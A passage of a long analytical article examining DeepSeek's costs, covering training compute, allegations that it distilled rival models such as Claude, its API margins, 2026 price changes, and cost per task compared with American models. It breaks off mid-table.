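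All this makes a strong case that DeepSeek led the companies that publish their models, but a less convincing one that it led everyone. One reader of Scher's post said Llama 3.1 405B was widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor efficiency, which would make it an easy model to beat. Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in the efficiency of its methods. Epoch based that guess on comparing V3 with what the American companies had released, since they keep their training costs secret.

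Patel and colleagues' own article also gives a reason to doubt that DeepSeek was first. They note that Google released a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price. This suggests that DeepSeek was not alone in making capable models cheap, though the price does not establish what Google spent on training.

### A further fivefold fall

Patel and colleagues agreed with Amodei that costs usually fall about fourfold a year, and they were unsurprised that a model from December 2024 needed less compute than GPT-4o, which came out that May. They also wrote that nobody should be shocked if costs fell "another 5x" by the end of 2025. At that rate, training a model as good as V3 would cost about $1.1 million.

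They did not say whether they meant the cost of training models or of using them. The forecast held up for both, as far as anyone can measure. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given benchmark score fell at least fivefold a year over a period that covers nearly all of 2025. The fall was uneven. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31x a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7x. People who always wanted the best model did not benefit, because the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose 3x to 18x a year.

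For training, Scher's data allow a fairly direct check. One of his ability levels starts with a model dated 24 December 2024, almost certainly V3, which DeepSeek announced two days later. Another starts on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Both series end on 10 September 2025.

| First model at this level | Yearly fall in training compute | Fall by 10 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2024 (probably V3) | 16.6x | about 7x |
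| 20 January 2025 (probably R1) | 25.9x | about 8x |

At V3's price per operation, a sevenfold fall brings its $5.6 million down to about $800,000.

Each of these rates comes from only five models, and they may be too high for several reasons. The reader who criticised Llama 3.1 405B noted that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks, or to have seen the questions during training. More of the newer models also had reasoning training, which can raise a model's score with little extra training compute but makes its answers longer and so more expensive for users. And if a model learned from a stronger model's outputs, its training compute does not include the compute used to train the stronger one. The same reader still thought yearly falls of 16x to 26x were reasonable, "maybe slightly high", for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Even if these problems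 exaggerated the fall since V3 by 40%, the compute needed to reach V3's level would still have dropped fivefold by September, with more than three months of the year left.

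## How far DeepSeek relied on other companies' models

Catching up usually costs less than leading, partly because the leaders have already paid for some of the work. The follower's accounts don't include that spending. American companies and officials also accuse DeepSeek of training its models on the answers of American models. In September 2026, three US agencies wrote that the $5.6 million figure for V3 was misleading for this reason.

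### What a follower gets for free

AI companies spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, and a follower that knows which ideas succeeded can skip some of the experiments. Denain and Wu mention several ways to find out, including publications, rumours and close study of a finished model's behaviour. Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, yet several companies released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates the compute used for R1, including V3, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and for o1 at ten times as much, though the o1 figure is largely a guess.

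A quick copy may also be worse than the original. Academics who knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, built their own version within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that their version took about half as much computing, but it scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Published methods are free to everyone. DeepSeek used mixtures of experts from Google's research and multi-token prediction from Meta's, but it also publishes its own methods, which American companies can use. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas helps followers much more than leaders. Copying also takes time, since a follower that fully understood a new model on its release day might still need three months to train its own. Nobody adds the cost of Google's early research to the price of GPT-4, so it would be odd to hold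 the savings from published research against DeepSeek in particular.

Training on another model's outputs helps the company with the weaker model much more. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. People call this distillation, although the word originally meant training on the stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token, which outsiders usually cannot see. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which the American companies' terms of use forbid.

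### The allegation about R1

In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs of OpenAI's models. In April, the US House Select Committee on the CCP concluded in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that the model behind DeepSeek's chatbot "appears to have been built using stolen U.S. technology".

That September, DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Its researchers acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, including any AI-generated text on them.

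Scientific American asked two specialists about the denial. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who had refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Copying o1's reasoning would also have been difficult, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of it.

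But the denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It leaves open whether DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 on ordinary answers from those models, or on answers from other companies' models. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check.

Researchers have studied the models' writing to try to settle how far DeepSeek relied on other companies' models. One method compares the words and phrases that different models overuse, and its results could suggest that DeepSeek moved from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI was unsure how much to make of this, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the behaviour could have come from AI-generated text on the web. DeepSeek's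 statement about its web data leaves open the same innocent explanation for its models.

### Anthropic counts the exchanges

Early in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them, of distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic put numbers on its accusation. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it published further figures, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected:

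| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure given |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
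| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges in the February report. In some prompts, it asked Claude to imagine and write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce examples for training a reasoning model. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. It also had Claude rewrite answers on politically sensitive subjects to suit Chinese censorship.

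Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic gave a detailed description but did not publish the logs. It competes with DeepSeek, and argued in the same post that its findings strengthened the case for US controls on chip exports.

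Whether the exchanges could have lowered V3's cost depends more on their dates than on Anthropic's motives. In its February post, Anthropic did not date the exchanges it described or name any DeepSeek model they helped to train. The 12.1 million exchanges took place in July 2026, a year and a half after V3 and R1, so they cannot have made V3 cheaper. They might have helped with a recent model such as V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September.

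### The US agencies' case against the $5.6 million

The US government took up the issue in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in a memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department also ordered its diplomats to warn other countries about distilled models, according to a Reuters story carried by GMA Network.

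On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory alleging that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of how these companies develop models, and "not merely a supplement", in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

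This advisory does name V3 and R1. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies alleged DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since late 2024 to help train both. They called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation".

The list of American models that DeepSeek allegedly used does not fit this claim well. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list existed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The others include Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5, released that summer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. The agencies may have used "V3" and "R1" to include later versions, such as V3.2, in which case much of their evidence concerns models that the $5.6 million did not cover. A campaign that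 began in late 2024 would also have had only weeks or a few months to contribute to the original V3.

SecureWorld also points out that the agencies took the cost figure from DeepSeek's own technical report and offered no independent calculation. The agencies did not say how much data went into V3 or what it was worth.

China's government rejected the advisory the next day. The Foreign Ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, but also defended distillation as "a common practice" among AI companies worldwide and accused the United States of double standards (The Washington Times, 2026). In July Beijing had accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese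 Examples*, 2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

For the original V3 and R1, DeepSeek has acknowledged relying on other companies' models only through AI-generated text in its web data. The claim that it deliberately collected answers from rivals' models for these two is based on OpenAI's suspicions and on an advisory whose dates mostly point to later models. The evidence that it collected such answers in 2026 is stronger, though it still comes from the accusers.

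### What distillation can save

DeepSeek itself ran one of the best-known public experiments on distillation. It had R1 write about 800,000 example answers and used them to train Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, which Alibaba had already pre-trained. Epoch AI compares the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
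|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model came within five points of R1. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. GPQA's science questions require more knowledge, and a small model has less room for it.

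A footnote in the same article says that the Qwen models learned from R1's full probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* says that they learned from R1's written answers. Learning from written answers makes the experiment more relevant to the dispute, since those are all that a competitor can get from Claude or ChatGPT.

Epoch AI had to rely on weaker evidence to estimate the saving from distillation across a wide range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on other tests, especially those that require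 a lot of knowledge.

Epoch AI guessed, without much confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold. It doubted that this would make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. Distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do less well elsewhere. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower still has to pay for.

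Leading companies can also withhold their best models or make copying harder. Anthropic said in October 2026 that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes.

Still, at least one Chinese company appears to have thought that giving up distillation would slow it down. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly accepted slower progress when he barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

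### How much of V3's low cost this could explain

Distillation does not need much data. The 800,000 answers from R1 averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion in total. For exchanges with Claude, Epoch AI uses Nathan Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens each. Applying that to Anthropic's counts gives a rough comparison:

| Data | Examples or exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1's answers for training the Qwen models | 800,000 | 4 billion |
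| DeepSeek's use of Claude, reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| MiniMax's use of Claude, reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
| DeepSeek's use of Claude in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121 billion |
| V3's pre-training text | – | 14.8 trillion |

The 150,000 exchanges contain less than half as many tokens as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and those in which Claude only graded answers would have added little text for a model to learn from. The exchanges could have improved a model's reasoning in some areas, but would hardly have been enough to build one. The July figure is about 30 times the size of the R1 set, but it probably overstates the amount of new text because programs that work on long tasks repeatedly send the same material to the model.

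Anthropic counted only what it detected, and DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's models more. But even if DeepSeek secretly collected 4 billion tokens of answers for V3, they would have cost $60,000 at $15 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charged for Sonnet output in 2024 and 2025. That is about 1% of the reported $5.576 million. "The true cost of the data" is large only if it includes a share of what the American companies had spent on developing their models.

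Training on text from other companies' models would not have shortened V3's training run, because a token takes the same amount of computation whether Claude or a person wrote it. Distillation reduces GPU-hours only if it lets a developer train a smaller model or use less text, and DeepSeek's token count was normal. V3's sparse design accounts for nearly all of the gap in GPU-hours with Llama 3.1 405B, so distillation can explain almost none of it.

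Distillation could have affected how good a model DeepSeek got for its money, but some of V3's quality must have come from another source. Before any post-training, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge and competition mathematics. Answers collected for post-training cannot have raised those scores, though AI-generated text in the pre-training data might have.

Answers from rivals' models would have been most likely to help in post-training. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its internal R1 model helped produce the reasoning examples, while V2.5 wrote answers on other subjects, which people then checked. If DeepSeek also used answers from GPT-4o or Claude, they may partly explain how well V3 performed against those models.

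If training on rivals' answers improved V3 as much as doubling its training compute would have, DeepSeek would have needed about $11 million to do as well without them. V3's expected cost was $10.6 million, assuming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was just as good and costs fall fourfold a year. Distillation on that scale would therefore explain almost all of why V3 cost half as much as expected. No public evidence shows that it helped the original V3 that much.

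## What DeepSeek's token prices show about its costs

In January 2025, DeepSeek charged developers about $2.20 per million tokens generated by R1. OpenAI charged $60 for o1, or 27 times as much, although the two models did about equally well on benchmarks. This price gap doesn't show how much the companies' costs differed, because a token price consists of the cost of running the model plus a margin, and outsiders could see neither part.

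Epoch AI thought the price gap came mostly from margins. It believed DeepSeek sold R1 for little more than it cost to run while OpenAI added a large markup, though R1 might also have been somewhat more efficient. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling "at cost to gain market share." They also attributed some of the gap to the model's design, since latent attention reduces the memory needed for each conversation.

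They added that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was considerably cheaper than R1, and doubted that Google was selling it at cost. So at least one American company could also sell a reasoning model cheaply.

### From chip-hours to tokens

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of the chips divided by the number of tokens they process in an hour. DeepSeek published figures for both on 1 March 2025, in an overview of the system that runs V3 and R1. The figures cover 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the two models used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to a translation of the overview in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025).

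A server generating answers produced about 14,800 tokens per second, or 53 million an hour. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the server cost $16 an hour, so a million output tokens cost about 30 cents. The translation gives 14,800 as the speed of a single H800, but that figure matches the daily totals only if it is for a whole server.

Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a server must have been writing about 700 answers at once. This number, called the batch size, strongly affects cost because a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to write a token, and each fetch can serve many answers. A server that wrote one answer at a time at that speed would cost $212 per million tokens.

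Mixture-of-experts models need especially large batches. Each of V3's experts handles on average one token in 32, so a batch of 700 gives each expert only about 22 tokens. DeepSeek therefore spread the experts over many servers and pooled the tokens of all those servers' users.

Large batches also make each user wait longer. In January, Epoch AI put R1's speed at around 50 tokens per second, more than twice the average DeepSeek reported a month later. If the two figures are comparable, some of the low cost came from serving users more slowly.

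Reading is cheaper than writing because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt together. Servers that read prompts each handled 73,700 tokens per second, which works out at 6 cents per million. But 56.3% of these tokens came from a cache on disk, where DeepSeek stores the results of processing text that users have sent before, such as the earlier part of a conversation. If cached tokens cost almost nothing, new ones cost about 14 cents per million.

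Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists the prices that DeepSeek charged for R1:

| Type of token | Estimated cost per million | R1's price per million | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | close to zero | $0.14 | very high |
| New input | $0.14 | $0.55 | 4 |
| Output | $0.30 | $2.19 | 7 |

Outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's logs, but they can estimate whether H800s could work this fast. V3 needs about four operations per active parameter to generate a token at the average text length DeepSeek reported, about 5,000 tokens. At the claimed speed, each chip would have carried out about 274 trillion operations per second, or 28% of its 16-bit peak. Pre-training V3 used 35% of that peak, so the claimed speed is believable.

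The cost per token also depends on software. When V4 came out in April 2026, it ran badly on chips made by Nvidia's rival AMD. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within 26 days, which cut the cost per token on those chips by the same factor.

### The 545% margin

DeepSeek used the same figures to calculate a theoretical profit:

| | Amount | Price | Total for the day |
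|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion tokens | $0.14 per million | $47,900 |
| New input | 266 billion tokens | $0.55 per million | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion tokens | $2.19 per million | $367,900 |
| Theoretical revenue | | | about $562,000 |
| Chips | 1,814 for 24 hours | $2 an hour | $87,072 |

DeepSeek gives the revenue as $562,027, which exceeds the cost by $474,955, or 545% of the cost. Companies usually state gross margin as a share of revenue, so it can never exceed 100%. By that measure DeepSeek's theoretical margin was 84.5%, not the 545% profit margin that The Decoder reported.

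The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* calculated that the theoretical revenue would come to just over $200 million a year. DeepSeek warned that its real revenue was substantially lower. The calculation assumes every token was billed at R1's prices, although V3 cost less, developers got a discount at night, and people using the website or app paid nothing.

The cost figure is also on the low side. It covers chips only while they were serving users, and The Decoder notes that DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training at night. The service needed 278 servers at its busiest. If DeepSeek had paid for all of them around the clock, the daily cost would have been about $107,000 and the 545% figure would have fallen to 426%. The calculation also excludes staff and the training of the models.

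### Whether DeepSeek sold at a loss

On these numbers, DeepSeek did not sell R1 at a loss. Its theoretical revenue was nearly $13 per chip-hour, so the service would have made money even if the chips had cost several times the assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek would also have covered its chip costs if users had paid R1's prices for 15.5% of the tokens and received the rest free.

V3's normal output price was $1.1 per million tokens, half of R1's. If its input price was also half of R1's, customers would have had to pay for 31% of the tokens for DeepSeek to cover its costs. In January, however, DeepSeek was still selling V3's output at an introductory price of about $0.3, almost exactly what it cost to produce a month later. That discounted price could therefore be described as "at cost", but the R1 price that had caused the excitement could not.

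The service as a whole probably lost money, because so many people used it for free. DeepSeek's reported revenue for 2025 comes to roughly $18,000 a day. That would pay for only about a fifth of the chips that served V3 and R1 on one day in February, if that day was typical of the year.

Later evidence also suggests that DeepSeek's API, through which developers pay to use its models in their own programs, was very profitable. 张's article on the financial data reported in August 2026 puts the API's gross margin at 82.9%, close to the theoretical 84.5%, although DeepSeek has not confirmed the 82.9% figure.

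The disclosure undercuts half of Epoch AI's explanation for the price gap between R1 and o1, since DeepSeek's margin was large. The other half may well be right. If o1 had cost as little to run as R1, OpenAI's price would have been about 200 times its cost. If OpenAI had used DeepSeek's sevenfold markup, o1 would have cost about $8 per million output tokens to run. OpenAI has published neither o1's size nor its serving costs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $60 price was profit.

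### A discount, then a fourfold rise

DeepSeek both raised and cut its prices substantially in 2026. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. The prices in force until August come from DeepSeek's page for developers, and those that replaced them come from its *Models & Pricing*. The April prices for V4-Pro were calculated from the size of the later discount.

| Model and period | Cached input | New input | Output |
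|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, April list price | – | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| V4-Pro, reduced price | 0.003625 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| V4-Pro from 16 August, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| V4-Pro from 16 August, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| V4-Flash until 16 August | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| V4-Flash from 16 August, off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| V4-Flash from 16 August, peak | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| V4.1-Flash from 10 September, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
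| V4.1-Flash from 10 September, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

At first V4-Pro cost about 12 times as much as V4-Flash, though it uses only about four times as many parameters for each token. Reuters reporter Baptista wrote in April that DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". The company said V4-Pro's price could fall sharply in the second half of the year, once it had large numbers of servers with Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips.

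The price fell much sooner. DeepSeek introduced a temporary 75% discount and made it permanent on 22 May, according to Hassann (2026) in *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Is Now Permanent*. V4-Pro then cost about three times as much as V4-Flash, a smaller gap than the difference in active parameters would suggest. Either DeepSeek had found more capacity or it had decided that winning customers mattered more. Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that the cut started a price war in China.

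At the end of June, DeepSeek announced that it would double its prices at busy times. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared the plan to how electricity markets manage demand. On 6 August, DeepSeek gave notice that prices would rise, perhaps substantially, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026). A week later, DeepSeek (2026) announced the new rates, which would take effect on 16 August. Output prices for both models more than quadrupled at peak hours and more than doubled at other times. The price of cached input for V4-Pro rose twelvefold at peak hours, though it had been close to zero.

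*DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's stated reason as "to allocate resources more reasonably". The timetable supports this, since peak hours run from 9 to 12 and from 14 to 18 on weekdays in Beijing, which is the Chinese office day and only about a fifth of the week. If DeepSeek had only needed to recover a higher cost per token, it would have had no reason to charge twice as much at ten in the morning as at ten at night.

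But a shortage of chips during office hours does not by itself explain why the price also doubled at night. One possible reason is that DeepSeek can use idle chips for research, so they are valuable to it even when few customers are awake. Another is that DeepSeek wanted to earn more, because, as Rai points out, Liang had to consider investors' expectations for the first time. If the API was already earning a gross margin of about 83%, DeepSeek did not need to raise prices to cover the cost of its chips.

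V4-Pro's output now cost 14% more than April's list price at peak hours and 43% less at other times, while new input was cheaper at all hours. The prices therefore don't clearly show whether Huawei's servers had brought the relief DeepSeek expected.

### What V4.1-Flash's price suggests about its cost

On 10 September, DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash and lowered its prices, saying that the new design let it serve more users at a lower cost. The sizes of the cuts fit this explanation fairly well. V4.1-Flash uses 38% fewer parameters than V4-Flash to read a token, and new input became 32% cheaper. Its cache needs a quarter as much chip memory and an eighth as much disk space as V4-Flash's, and cached input became 57% cheaper. It uses more parameters than V4-Flash to write a token, and output became only 9% cheaper.

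DeepSeek passed on a real saving with its September cut, but did not undo the August increase. Even off-peak, output still cost more than twice as much as it had in July.

DeepSeek also planned to phase out V4-Pro and send its users to V4.1-Flash at the lower price. This would have freed chips, because V4-Pro uses about three times as many parameters as V4.1-Flash to write each token. DeepSeek later withdrew the plan, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) by Yotta Labs, a company that sells access to computing. V4.1-Flash's price had not changed by mid-October.

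### What other companies charge for the same models

Other companies that run DeepSeek's open-weight models have no obvious reason to lose money on them, so their prices are independent evidence of what the models cost to serve.

This evidence counts against a subsidy for V4-Flash. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists the model at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, about a third below what DeepSeek charged before the August increase. Customers willing to wait up to a day pay half as much for output. DeepSeek's V3 figures also imply that V4-Flash's output costs about 11 cents per million tokens, assuming that chips cost $2 per hour and that the cost of writing a token rises in proportion to active parameters. DeepSeek charged 28 cents for that output before the increase and 66 to 132 cents afterwards.

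V4-Pro is more likely than V4-Flash to be subsidized. SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek V4 API Pricing* lists it at $1.60 for input and $3.135 for output, more than three times DeepSeek's reduced prices. SiliconFlow charged almost exactly what DeepSeek did for V4-Flash, so it was not simply an expensive host. V4-Pro may be hard for smaller companies to run cheaply, because its 1.6 trillion parameters need many chips and many simultaneous users. But SiliconFlow's V4-Pro prices are also just 8% below DeepSeek's original list price for input and 10% below for output, which suggests that it may have set a discount in April and never updated it.

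By the same rough scaling from V3, V4-Pro's output would cost about 40 cents per million tokens, less than half the reduced price of 87 cents. This assumes that DeepSeek could keep its batches as large as V3's and still get chips for $2 an hour. If chips were as scarce as DeepSeek said, using them for V4-Pro could have meant turning away other paying work, even if each token sold for more than it cost.

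### Rivals cut their prices

OpenAI lowered the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output the day before DeepSeek officially released V4-Flash at the end of July, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. 黄 puts the cut at 80% and reports that Alibaba and Tencent also lowered some of their prices. He writes that DeepSeek's price advantage was disappearing quickly.

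If the new price still covers the cost of running Luna, at least four fifths of the old price was margin, unless OpenAI had also just found a much cheaper way to run the model. The cut is some evidence for Epoch AI's view that American companies had been charging large markups, though it involves a different model and came a year and a half later. OpenAI could also be accepting a loss to keep its customers.

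The prices collected by Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, show how much the market had changed by September:

| Model | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 Flash | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 |
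| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |

During Chinese office hours, OpenAI's small model cost the same as DeepSeek's for output and less for new input. DeepSeek was far cheaper than the larger American models. Output from OpenAI's Sol cost 33 times as much as off-peak output from DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. But Moonshot, a Chinese company that also faces US chip controls, charged nearly as much as OpenAI did for Sol, so the price gap isn't simply between Chinese and American companies.

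DeepSeek's largest remaining advantage was in cached input. Franzen gives the example of an agent that rereads the same 500,000 tokens 100 times, which would cost $0.15 with V4.1-Flash off-peak, $15 with Kimi K3, $20 with Sol and $25 with Opus 5. DeepSeek's small cache makes a low price possible, but its rivals have not disclosed what cached tokens cost them, so the gap of 100 times or more may again be largely their margins.

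## Cost per task as measured by evaluators

In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for V4-Flash, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Rai. By token price, Fable 5 was 179 times as expensive. But when the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models the same tasks, Fable 5 cost about 105 times as much per task. Customers pay for every token a model uses on a task, and models differ widely in how many they use.

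### Why token prices are a poor guide

Reasoning models write far more than the answer the user asked for. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens went on reasoning across its test runs. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, OpenAI's o1 wrote more than 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks, eight times as many as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

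Models with low token prices can use the most tokens per task. In *OckBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and solved 21.5% of the problems. A much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%. The small model would be cheaper per correct answer only if its tokens cost less than about a fourteenth as much as the larger model's. *MALBO* (2025), a study of teams of AI agents, found that Qwen-3 cost more to run than Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite having lower token prices.

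Models also divide text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that Qwen-3.5-9B counted about twice as many input tokens as OpenAI's models did for the same text.

Caching matters most for agents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down a coding agent's bill at Moonshot's list prices for Kimi K3. With the model at low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1-Flash, the same tokens would cost about a thirtieth as much. The saving is much smaller than the hundredfold gap in cached prices suggests, because output accounts for most of the cost.

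Failed attempts cost money too. In the same study, the agent worked from the original report of a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. It fixed the bug 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% of the time at high effort. Retrying until the bug is fixed would take about two attempts on average at low effort, so low effort saves money only if each attempt costs less than about half as much as one at high effort.

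Two formulas capture these differences:

cost per attempt = (new input tokens × price) + (cached input tokens × price) + (output tokens × price)

cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The second formula assumes that the user can recognise a failure and that every new attempt has the same chance of success. In practice, a model that has failed a task once is often more likely to fail it again.

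### V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini at list prices

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared the costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in May 2026. CAISI used these prices per million tokens:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

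V4 Pro was more expensive for new input and cheaper for the other two, so which model costs less depends on the task. Suppose that an exam question takes up 1,000 tokens and each model writes 20,000 tokens in reply, most of them reasoning:

- V4 Pro: $0.0017 for input + $0.0696 for output = $0.071
- GPT-5.4 mini: $0.0008 for input + $0.09 for output = $0.091

V4 Pro is 21% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini if both models write the same number of tokens. The two cost the same if V4 Pro writes about 25,600 tokens, or 1.3 times as many as GPT-5.4 mini.

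An agent might use 65,000 tokens of new input, 900,000 of cached input and 35,000 of output on a task, roughly the proportions in the coding study. That task would cost $0.248 with V4 Pro and $0.274 with GPT-5.4 mini, so V4 Pro would lose its price advantage if it used about 10% more tokens of every kind than GPT-5.4 mini.

When costs are this close, the price of cached input can determine which model is cheaper. A week before CAISI published its results, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) listed V4 Pro's cached input at $0.145, ten times the price CAISI used. At that price, V4 Pro would have cost a third more than GPT-5.4 mini on the agent task.

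DeepSeek then changed its prices twice more. The next table applies them to the same two tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini's prices held constant:

| Model and prices | Exam question | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
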